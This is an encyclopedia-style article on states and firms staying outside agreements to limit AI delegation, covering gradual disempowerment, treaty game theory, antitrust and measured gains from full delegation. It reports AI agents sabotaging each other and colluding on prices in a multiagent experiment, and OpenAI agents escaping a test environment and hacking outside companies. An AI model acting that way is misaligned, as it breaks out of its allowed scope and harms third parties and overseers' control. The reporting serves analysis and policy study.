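# Holdouts and Non-Signatories Outside Agreements to Limit AI Delegation

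## What an agreement to limit AI delegation is, and who can stand outside it

An agreement to limit AI delegation is a treaty or other joint commitment whose members promise to leave certain decisions to humans. Its scope might be as narrow as the launch of nuclear weapons or as wide as the management of companies. A party is a state or firm that the agreement binds. A signatory has signed the agreement but may not yet be bound by it. Everyone else is outside the agreement and can keep delegating to AI systems the decisions that the parties have promised to leave to humans.

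Delegation here means letting an AI system make decisions or do work that a person would otherwise handle. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, places decision authority on a continuum between human and machine and distinguishes it from autonomy. In a purchasing department, for example, a capable AI agent may research suppliers for days without help but still need a manager's signature before it spends anything. A crude script that reorders paper whenever stock runs low without needing approval has more authority than that agent. Full delegation is the machine end of the continuum, where no step requires a human decision.

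*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a richer definition, in which handing over a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority can be transferred without the other two. For example, a company that lets an agent sign contracts has given up the authority to decide, but a court may still hold the company to those contracts. A limit on delegation governs authority, so a person has to make the decision, not just answer for the result afterwards.

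### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for such limits. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which happens because AI systems replace the people who run them. It doesn't require any AI to seize power or deceive anyone. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well today because they depend on them. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and already tend to listen to them less. If AI does the work and staffs the security forces, economies and governments will no longer depend on people in these ways, and votes and boycotts will lose much of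 their force.

Competition pushes firms and states to delegate decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, so firms that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't, and perhaps go out of business. States face the same pressure from rivals in defence, economic planning and regulation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds a mechanism inside each institution. Once officials come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, deeper delegation looks rational. The people who used to decide then lose the skill, and later can't contest what the machines do. A country could get stuck this way without any foreign rival, although rivalry speeds it up.

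Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls Kulveit and colleagues' scenario technologically deterministic. He argues that they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so their society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, as depositors do in a bank run, and to organise long before the machines arrive. This objection is fair, and it makes agreements to limit delegation more likely than the original scenario suggests, though not universal. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes, and if some countries revolt against automation while others embrace it, some will stay outside the agreements.

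*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. A state that accepts this argument might stay outside an agreement in good faith, because it thinks the parties are wrong.

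### Whether aligned AI would end the pressure

Even if every AI system faithfully served whoever runs it, firms would still face pressure to delegate to AI, because their competitors do and they want to survive. Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole, and that somebody has to establish alignment again at each level, from the single model to the group of agents to the society around them. He cites, among other evidence, an experiment with models trained to follow the ethical constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he collects shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they illustrate his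 claim but don't prove it.

One good reply is that a faithful AI adviser would see where the race leads, tell its owner, and help negotiate a way out. Good representation would also become cheap, so poor citizens and small states could have advisers as able as anyone's. On this view, aligned AI makes agreements easier to reach and outsiders easier to persuade, and people who now own things would keep them, with machines looking after their interests.

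Defenders of the disempowerment argument respond by imagining several small states in an arms race, each with its own superbly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might start a new one over who can commit first to a threat. The side with the weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of eventually losing out for reasons it can't foresee. So the disagreement is about whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together, which is an empirical question. Some who worry about disempowerment admit they aren't certain of the answer.

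In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three copies of the same model rewrite one piece of server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them at the start that the others existed. The agents assumed sabotage and retaliated by disabling each other's accounts and writing programs that hunted down rival processes. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unresolved after the four hours allowed. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though the agents often locked the others out first.

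That seems to give the hopeful side only limited support. The agents were copies of one model, and their problem was largely a misunderstanding that a human could clear up. Two governments with opposed interests are in a worse position. In the same work, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. In a pricing game, sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, solving their collective action problem at the buyers' expense. Better coordination among AI systems could equally help the parties to an agreement or a group of outsiders.

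### Limits on development and limits on delegation

Most detailed proposals for AI treaties would restrict the development of more capable systems, not delegation to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete of these, a model treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting AI development until researchers know how to make it safe.

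In the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China lead a coalition open to all states, and each of the two can veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Other articles cover chip sales, inspections and force, and withdrawal.

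The draft deliberately leaves existing models in use so that the world keeps their benefits. A company in a party state could therefore delegate every decision to an existing model without approaching a training limit, so a limit on delegation has to govern how models are used. An agreement could also let laboratories build whatever they like while requiring courts and ministries to keep human judges and officials. The two kinds of limit do support each other, since a cap on capability also caps what anyone gains by delegating.

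Using a model is harder to detect than training one. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while running a finished model, called inference, can work with slow links. Inspectors can therefore connect the chips with slow cables, so that they can still run existing models but can't train a new frontier model. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is making a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, and they don't know how hard monitoring inference would be.

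A delegation limit requires more than that. Two banks could run the same model on the same chips and get the same loan recommendations, while an officer at one reads each file and sometimes says no, and an officer at the other clicks "approve" four hundred times a day. Inspecting the chips would not distinguish the banks, so an inspector would have to study staffing, records, and how often the humans overrule the machine. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to have strong incentives to delegate regardless of the letter or spirit of the law. Narrow limits are probably easier to police, because a criminal sentence or a missile launch is a single act for which the law can require a named person.

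Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, questions the common belief that coordination on AI is hopeless. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) points to four people who seem to be giving in to the arms race while saying that AI poses a huge, imminent risk to humanity. Even if her optimism is justified for agreements on building dangerous AI, which few organisations can do, it carries over badly to agreements on delegating to AI, which anyone with a subscription can do.

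### Five kinds of outsider

Formal membership is a poor guide to who might undermine an agreement. Taiwan doesn't count as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because of its disputed diplomatic status, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. A non-signatory is any state or firm that has not signed, whatever its reason. A holdout is a non-signatory that stays out in order to keep delegating to AI, or to get paid for joining. A free rider is any actor that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself, whether or not it has signed. The outsiders who could undo an agreement to limit delegation fall into five kinds.

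- A holdout state or firm refuses to join and keeps delegating. The nuclear parallel is India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the NPT and built weapons.
- A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts business by permitting what others restrict. A small country might, for instance, register investment funds that no human manages, and sell their services to customers in countries that require a human manager.
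- An exempt military belongs to a state that has joined, but the agreement doesn't reach it, or reaches it less. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, and their draft allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites.
- Diffuse users are many small actors, none important alone, such as people who run open-weight models at home. The developers of these models have published the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them.
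- An ownerless agent keeps running although no identifiable person directs it or answers for it. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that "effectively own themselves"; a trading program that pays its own server bills after its creator has walked away would be a simple case.

A harder case is a country that has joined the agreement and enforces it on companies, but where thousands of citizens still run unrestricted agents at home. The MIRI draft requires each party to prohibit and prevent forbidden activity within its borders. A delegation agreement on that model would cover these citizens and make their government answerable for them. But Scher and colleagues themselves say it isn't feasible to prevent people from using a model once developers have released its weights, so citizens running such models would in practice be outside the agreement.

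It seems better to sort cases by why the agreement fails to limit the activity. If a government tries to stop its citizens and can't, they are diffuse users, and other parties should probably help the government. If it could stop them but allows the activity because it is good for business, the country has become a haven even though it signed, and pressure makes more sense than help. If its own agencies are behind the accounts, the country is cheating. An agent whose creator nobody can find is ownerless, whichever country its server is in. One country can fit several of these descriptions at once, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to stop the activity.

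### The holdout argument

The case that outsiders will defeat any such agreement has six steps.

1. An actor that delegates fully gains an advantage over a rival that keeps the required human decisions.
2. That advantage can become decisive, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term is "decisive strategic advantage".
3. Some actors will stay outside any agreement.
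4. The parties cannot cheaply pressure those actors into joining or stopping.
5. Policing them regardless takes surveillance and force that concentrate power in whoever does the policing.
6. So either the parties leave, because they won't wait for an outsider to dominate them, or they stay and police, and the agreement itself takes power away from most people, which is the harm it was supposed to prevent.

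The argument works only if its premises all hold for the same outsider, and it is easy to switch from one kind of outsider to another without noticing. Home users are hard to police, but no single home user will dominate the United States. A great power might gain a decisive lead, but great powers are few and easy to locate. Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, with sanctions for reluctant ones. That would weaken the fourth premise for most countries, but not if the holdout is the United States or China. Ownerless agents would have to multiply or accumulate a great deal of money before the second premise applied to them. The argument is most dangerous when an outsider is both strong and out of reach. A large state that has joined but exempts its military comes closest to this.

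A weaker version of the argument drops the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. No country dominates another in this version, but the parties fall a little further behind each year until some government decides the loss is too great and leaves, which increases the loss for those who remain. For that reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

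The strength of either version depends on what the agreement covers. A rule that a human must authorise a nuclear launch has little effect on a party's trade or growth, so an outsider gains little economically by ignoring it, whatever it gains in war. A rule that humans must make the main decisions in every large company could be very expensive for the parties, and would give every kind of outsider something to sell.

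## Why staying outside can pay

An outsider keeps what it gains by delegating to AI and also benefits from whatever the parties' restraint protects. Economists have studied this combination in environmental treaties, where a country that keeps polluting still benefits from the cleaner air its neighbours pay for. Their work explains why outsiders are hard to persuade to join, even when everyone agrees that universal restraint would be better for all.

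### Free riders, holdouts, cheats and late joiners

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes what four of them did. The United States signed the protocol but refused to ratify it, partly for fear that polluting industries would move to countries without limits. It therefore behaved like a holdout, though it wasn't a non-signatory. Canada ratified but didn't adopt the policies it needed, and by 2005 it was emitting about 30% more than it had promised. That makes it a cheat, a party that breaks its promise while staying in the agreement, though Canada did so openly. Australia ratified about ten years late and then had to do very little to comply. Russia joined because its cap was so far above its actual emissions that it had spare permits,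 which made it a free rider even though it broke no rule.

Each of these calls for a different response. Inspectors have to catch a cheat. A holdout has chosen to stay out, so changing its mind takes better terms for joining or worse consequences for staying out. A late joiner may only need time or money. MIRI expects small states to hesitate over its proposed treaty because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and it wants rich founding members to do much of the monitoring early on. Outsiders may not be able to tell a late joiner from a holdout for years, and one can become the other. MIRI also expects firms in countries outside the treaty to lobby against joining, because they hope for profits that the treaty would forbid.

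Cheating on an agreement is often a smaller worry than leaving it. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* points out that a member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so any threat strong enough to keep members from leaving will also deter cheating. But that assumes the other members can detect cheating, which is hard under a limit on AI delegation.

Full membership does not end free riding either. If countries negotiate until everyone can accept the text, the resulting treaty may require little of anyone. For example, every state might sign a treaty that requires "human oversight" of AI decisions but lets each government define the phrase for itself.

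### Ten actors and one agreement

No world government enforces treaties, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of such treaties. In one, the size of the agreement, its terms and the outsiders' behaviour are determined jointly. In the other, countries meet repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. Both models indicate that self-enforcing environmental agreements can do little to improve on what countries would do without them.

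A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each of ten equal actors can either delegate fully or keep human decisions. An actor that delegates fully gains 3, but it also reduces the payoff of all ten actors, including itself, by 1 each. This reduction represents the shared loss of human influence.

If all ten delegate fully, each gains 3 and bears 10 of harm, ending at −7. If all restrain, each ends at 0. If nine restrain and one leaves, the leaver gains 3 and bears 1 of harm from its own delegation, ending at 2, while the others fall to −1. Each therefore prefers everyone restraining to everyone delegating, but would do better still as the only one to leave.

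Now suppose some of the ten form an agreement and do whatever is best for the members as a group. When one member restrains, it gives up 3 and saves every member 1, itself included. With two members, each restraint gives up 3 to save 2, so they delegate. With three, the loss equals the saving, and we assume that members delegate in a tie. With four, each restraint gives up 3 to save 4, so they restrain. An agreement of three or fewer therefore changes nothing, while in a larger one the members restrain and everyone outside delegates.

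| Members | Each member ends at | Each outsider ends at | A member that leaves would end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | 2 |
| 9 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| 3 or fewer | −7 | −7 | −7 |

From ten members down to five, a member always does better by leaving. It picks up 3, suffers 1 more harm, and the rest go on restraining without it. At four this changes. If one of the four leaves, restraint no longer pays the remaining three, they go back to delegating, and the leaver ends at −7 instead of −6. So nobody leaves. Nobody joins either, because an outsider that became the fifth member would drop from −3 to −5. Four is the only size that both restrains its members and lasts. (If ties went to restraint, three members would hold together, but they would end at −7, exactly where they would be with no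 agreement.)

If all ten actors delegate, they lose 70 in total, and the agreement of four reduces that to 42. Each of the six outsiders loses only half as much as a member. Every actor would like the agreement to exist without having to join it, so one that convinces the others early that it will never join may push four of them into forming the agreement.

Greater harm from delegation can also shrink the agreement. Suppose each delegator harms every actor by 2 instead of 1. Universal delegation now leaves each actor at −17, so cooperation is worth far more. But two members are now enough to make restraint worthwhile, so only two stay in, and they avoid a fifth of the total loss, compared with two fifths for the four members in the earlier case. If the harm goes back to 1 and the gain from delegating rises to 9, all ten stay in because the agreement collapses if any one leaves, yet each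 is only 1 better off than under universal delegation. Barrett describes the general result as depressing, since cooperation is often hardest where there is most to gain from it.

Repetition has limited power to hold an agreement together. In theory, patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any arrangement by threatening to punish whoever breaks it. Barrett objects that states renegotiate. Punishment usually hurts the punishers too, so after a breach they may prefer to forgive and start again, and a player considering leaving knows this. Two players can still sustain an arrangement under those conditions, but three or more may not be able to. A penalty of more than 2 on any player that left would keep all ten inside, if the others would impose it.

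### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The ten actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. If an actor takes the others' choices as given, delegating brings it a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so it ends up 2 better off whatever they do. Staying outside is therefore always better for an actor, unless it is a member whose departure would make the others abandon the agreement.

Other races have different payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The paper assumes, as advocates of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other military. If so, a rival about to lose has reason to attack first. Winning might also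 be no better than losing, because an AI that powerful could destroy the state that built it if it escaped control, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government.

In the paper's illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table lists the column player's payoff first.) Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. It can expect 10*p* from holding back and *p* + 1 from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This low threshold depends on the invented figures. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be one half.

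Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational state could race anyway. American leaders would build superintelligence if they saw a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China would build it otherwise, and regarded either outcome as the end of their country. Inspections that lowered the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, so states in a trust dilemma still need reason to trust each other.

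The ten actors could also be in a trust dilemma. Suppose delegation gains an actor nothing by itself and only stops rivals from undercutting it, so that it is worth half a point for every other actor that delegates. A lone delegator would then gain nothing and bear 1 of harm, so all ten would stay restrained without any penalty. But if three holdouts delegate regardless, the protection is worth 1.5 to each of the other seven, more than the harm of 1 from delegating, so they delegate too and every actor ends at −5.5.

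A firm's incentive to keep racing can change over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm compares how fast more research would raise its profits with how likely the disaster is over the same period. If another month of work would add 3% to profits at a 1% risk, the firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they never go far past that point. If each finds out only after a delay, each would prefer to stop second, and it's possible that neither ever stops. The firms also race until the disaster comes if each thinks it too likely that the other is the kind that never stops.

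### Which game delegation resembles

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developing the technology creates a danger that destroys the racer's own profits. Delegation harms people through use, and the harm is slow and shared. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI keeps all the savings this year. Its contribution to the loss of human influence is tiny and takes decades to matter, and the harm falls mostly on people who have nothing to do with the bank. So for firms, delegation looks like a prisoner's dilemma. With thousands of firms instead of ten, each would bear an even smaller share of the harm it causes.

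States are a harder case because much of the harm from delegation falls on their own citizens, whatever other governments do. In the ten-actor example, a state that lost 4 instead of 1 from its own delegation would keep humans making decisions even without a treaty. But the people who decide may not bear that loss. A ruler may want security forces that never refuse an order, even though citizens have reason to fear them.

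Some states may dislike full delegation and adopt it only because their rivals do, which would make it a trust dilemma. But a state that stood to gain a lot from delegation at home would be tempted even if no rival delegated. Some narrow rules might need little enforcement. For example, a state whose machines launched a nuclear missile by mistake would suffer the retaliation, so it has its own reason to keep humans in charge of launches. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence could be verified because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and wouldn't be integrated into the economy. Delegation meets neither condition because it is part of ordinary business.

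Treaties can also mix the two games. Barrett's example is trade sanctions on outsiders. Once enough countries have joined, the rest want to join too, although each would still prefer not to do what the treaty requires.

### What the AI companies said

AI companies already delegate much of their own research to AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone.

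The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement asks only for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the tools themselves before the government steps in.

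Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows alone risks defeat, but that is equally true in a trust dilemma. The two differ in whether a company would stop if it were sure its rivals had. At Davos in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. If both men meant it, the companies are in a trust dilemma. Such answers are weak evidence, however, because a company that intended to carry on would also want its rivals to believe it would stop.

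The companies' actions are slightly better evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused model training as a result. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay in November. So a company can slow down alone for a while, though neither case amounts to lasting restraint.

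A country that slows AI development alone may also lose less than people fear. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to draw on. This effect occurs only where outsiders depend on insiders' progress. It wouldn't apply to most delegation, since a foreign bank loses nothing when American banks keep their loan officers.

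In April Grace had asked what would go wrong if Hassabis, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk talked it over and decided to pause. She questioned whether they would really fail to work out verification and policing, or to bring in the other people they needed, such as China's leader. She asked whether he was beyond reason or incentives, or whether the four had nothing he wanted. She suspected that they weren't trying very hard.

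Part of Grace's argument soon looked right. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its gains in capability, and the other three publicly agreed with him the same day. Having few companies helps, as Barrett's theory would suggest, because each of the four knows that its exit could end the arrangement. But Grace hadn't mentioned the law, and the companies' customers sued six days later.

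### Antitrust law

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini say in a lawsuit that the companies behind these products illegally agreed to slow their progress and so reduced what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to a private agreement among rivals, not to a company deciding on its own to slow down or to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

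Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a joint pause might count as one of these. A company that pauses by itself under public pressure runs little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause work, but they also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

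Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks more generously, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

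Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the Trump administration dismissed companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out.

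Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about a formal exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but saw value in agency guidance, such as letters telling companies in advance how the Justice Department views a plan. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

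A pact among banks to have a person decide every loan would raise similar questions. It wouldn't cap the number of loans, so a court might weigh its effects instead of condemning it outright. But it would raise all the banks' costs, and they would have to argue, much as the engineers did, that competition on this point harms the public. A bank that stayed out on its lawyers' advice would be a non-signatory but not a holdout. A legislature could impose the same rule on every bank in the country without any antitrust problem, so agreements between firms to limit delegation will probably need a law behind them. Foreign competitors would be free to ignore that law unless their own governments passed one too.

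## What full delegation gains over keeping human decisions

In the ten-actor example, each actor gained 3 by delegating fully, but that number was invented. If the gain were below 1, an actor's own share of the harm would outweigh it, and nobody would need an agreement. So the threat from outsiders depends heavily on how much full delegation actually gains.

The delegation advantage is what an actor gains by delegating fully, compared with a rival that uses AI but keeps the required human decisions. A bank inside an agreement can let AI check an applicant's income, price the loan and draft the letter, as long as a loan officer makes the decision. A bank outside the agreement lets AI make the decision too. Many published measurements compare work with AI to work without it, so they overstate what the second bank gains over the first.

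The advantage of full delegation comes from speed, cost, scale and quality, less the losses from errors that a person would have caught. Suppose a loan officer earns $40 an hour and spends fifteen minutes on each application. That adds $10 to the cost of each loan, which matters little for a mortgage but can make a $100 payday loan unprofitable. The officer can also review only 32 applications a day, whereas a bank outside the agreement can run more copies of its software. But if the officer stops one bad loan in every 400 applications, and each would have lost the bank $5,000, the review saves an average of $12.50 per application. That is more than the officer costs, so the bank outside the agreement earns less per application.

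### Speed and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup of a program when hardware speeds up only part of it. If humans keep a share *h* of the original work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours and an AI works 50 times faster. An outsider that keeps no human steps finishes it in 2 hours. If people keep 10 of the original hours, the AI does the other 90 in 1.8 hours and the job takes 11.8, about 8.5 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get that below 10 hours. If people keep only 2 hours, the job takes just under 4, about 25 times faster than before.

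| Share of the original work that stays human | Party's speed-up | Full delegator's speed relative to the party |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25.5 times |
| 10% | 8.5 | 5.9 times |
| 2% | 25 | 2 times |
| 1% | 34 | 1.5 times |
| 0.1% | 48 | 1.05 times |

How much signatories lose by keeping human decisions therefore depends on which steps stay human and how fast the AI is. Requiring people to write every report would slow work severely, while requiring a person to sign the final version might barely slow it. The last column equals 1 + *h*(*s* − 1), so if AI is only 5 times faster than people, keeping 2% of the work human leaves the outsider 8% faster than signatories. If AI is 500 times faster, the same rule leaves the outsider about 11 times as fast. A limit that barely slows governments when they sign it could put them far behind as AI gets faster, even if its wording stays the same.

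Outsiders also have bottlenecks. Suppose 10% of the job consists of waiting for something that neither side can hurry, such as a laboratory test or a customer's reply. If AI is 50 times faster at everything else, an outsider that delegates fully is 8.5 times faster than before. A party that keeps humans doing a further 2% of the work is 7.3 times faster. The outsider is then about 17% faster than that party, rather than twice as fast.

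A party that keeps human decisions is worse off when it has to wait for people to make them. An application that arrives on Friday evening can wait until Monday morning for an approval that takes five minutes. Parties can reduce such delays by adding night shifts or hiring more approvers, but neither would help much in combat, where seconds may matter.

The work left to humans is already slowing AI companies. The Decoder reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. It also lists computing power as a limit, and firing the researchers would not remove that limit.

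### What agents finish without help

The best measurements of delegated work come from AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished the company's research tasks without a person stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

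OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. The rates probably also overstate how well full delegation would work, because researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect agents to manage, while a company that delegated everything would have to hand over the others too.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save a lot of time if somebody checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes fifteen minutes, and the person redoes every task the agent didn't finish alone. The average task then takes 1.87 hours of human time, a saving of 38%. Without the person, the saving is 100%, but more than half of the tasks come out unfinished or wrong. Errors also accumulate when one task feeds the next. If five steps each succeed 79% of the time, failures are independent,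 and nobody corrects them, all five succeed only 31% of the time.

In OpenAI's data for the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using a list of more than sixty AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. A rule that people must decide what to do would change little in those sessions.

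The number of AI agents is growing faster than the number of people who supervise them. In August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays (eight hours of running time) for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who did nothing but supervise would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday. If the number of agents per researcher rose tenfold, that would fall to about 8 minutes. At that scale, human review either becomes superficial or holds the agents back, which favours outsiders who have not agreed to keep it.

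The cost of human approval matters less in research done by AI agents than in small loans, where it is a much larger share of the total. OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. If a supervisor paid $100 an hour spent an hour a day approving the median researcher's agents, that would add about 4% to the bill.

### How much faster research goes

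Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so it falls short of full delegation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Work under a delegation limit might look roughly like this, with the AI doing hours of work and a person making one decision that takes minutes.

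METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

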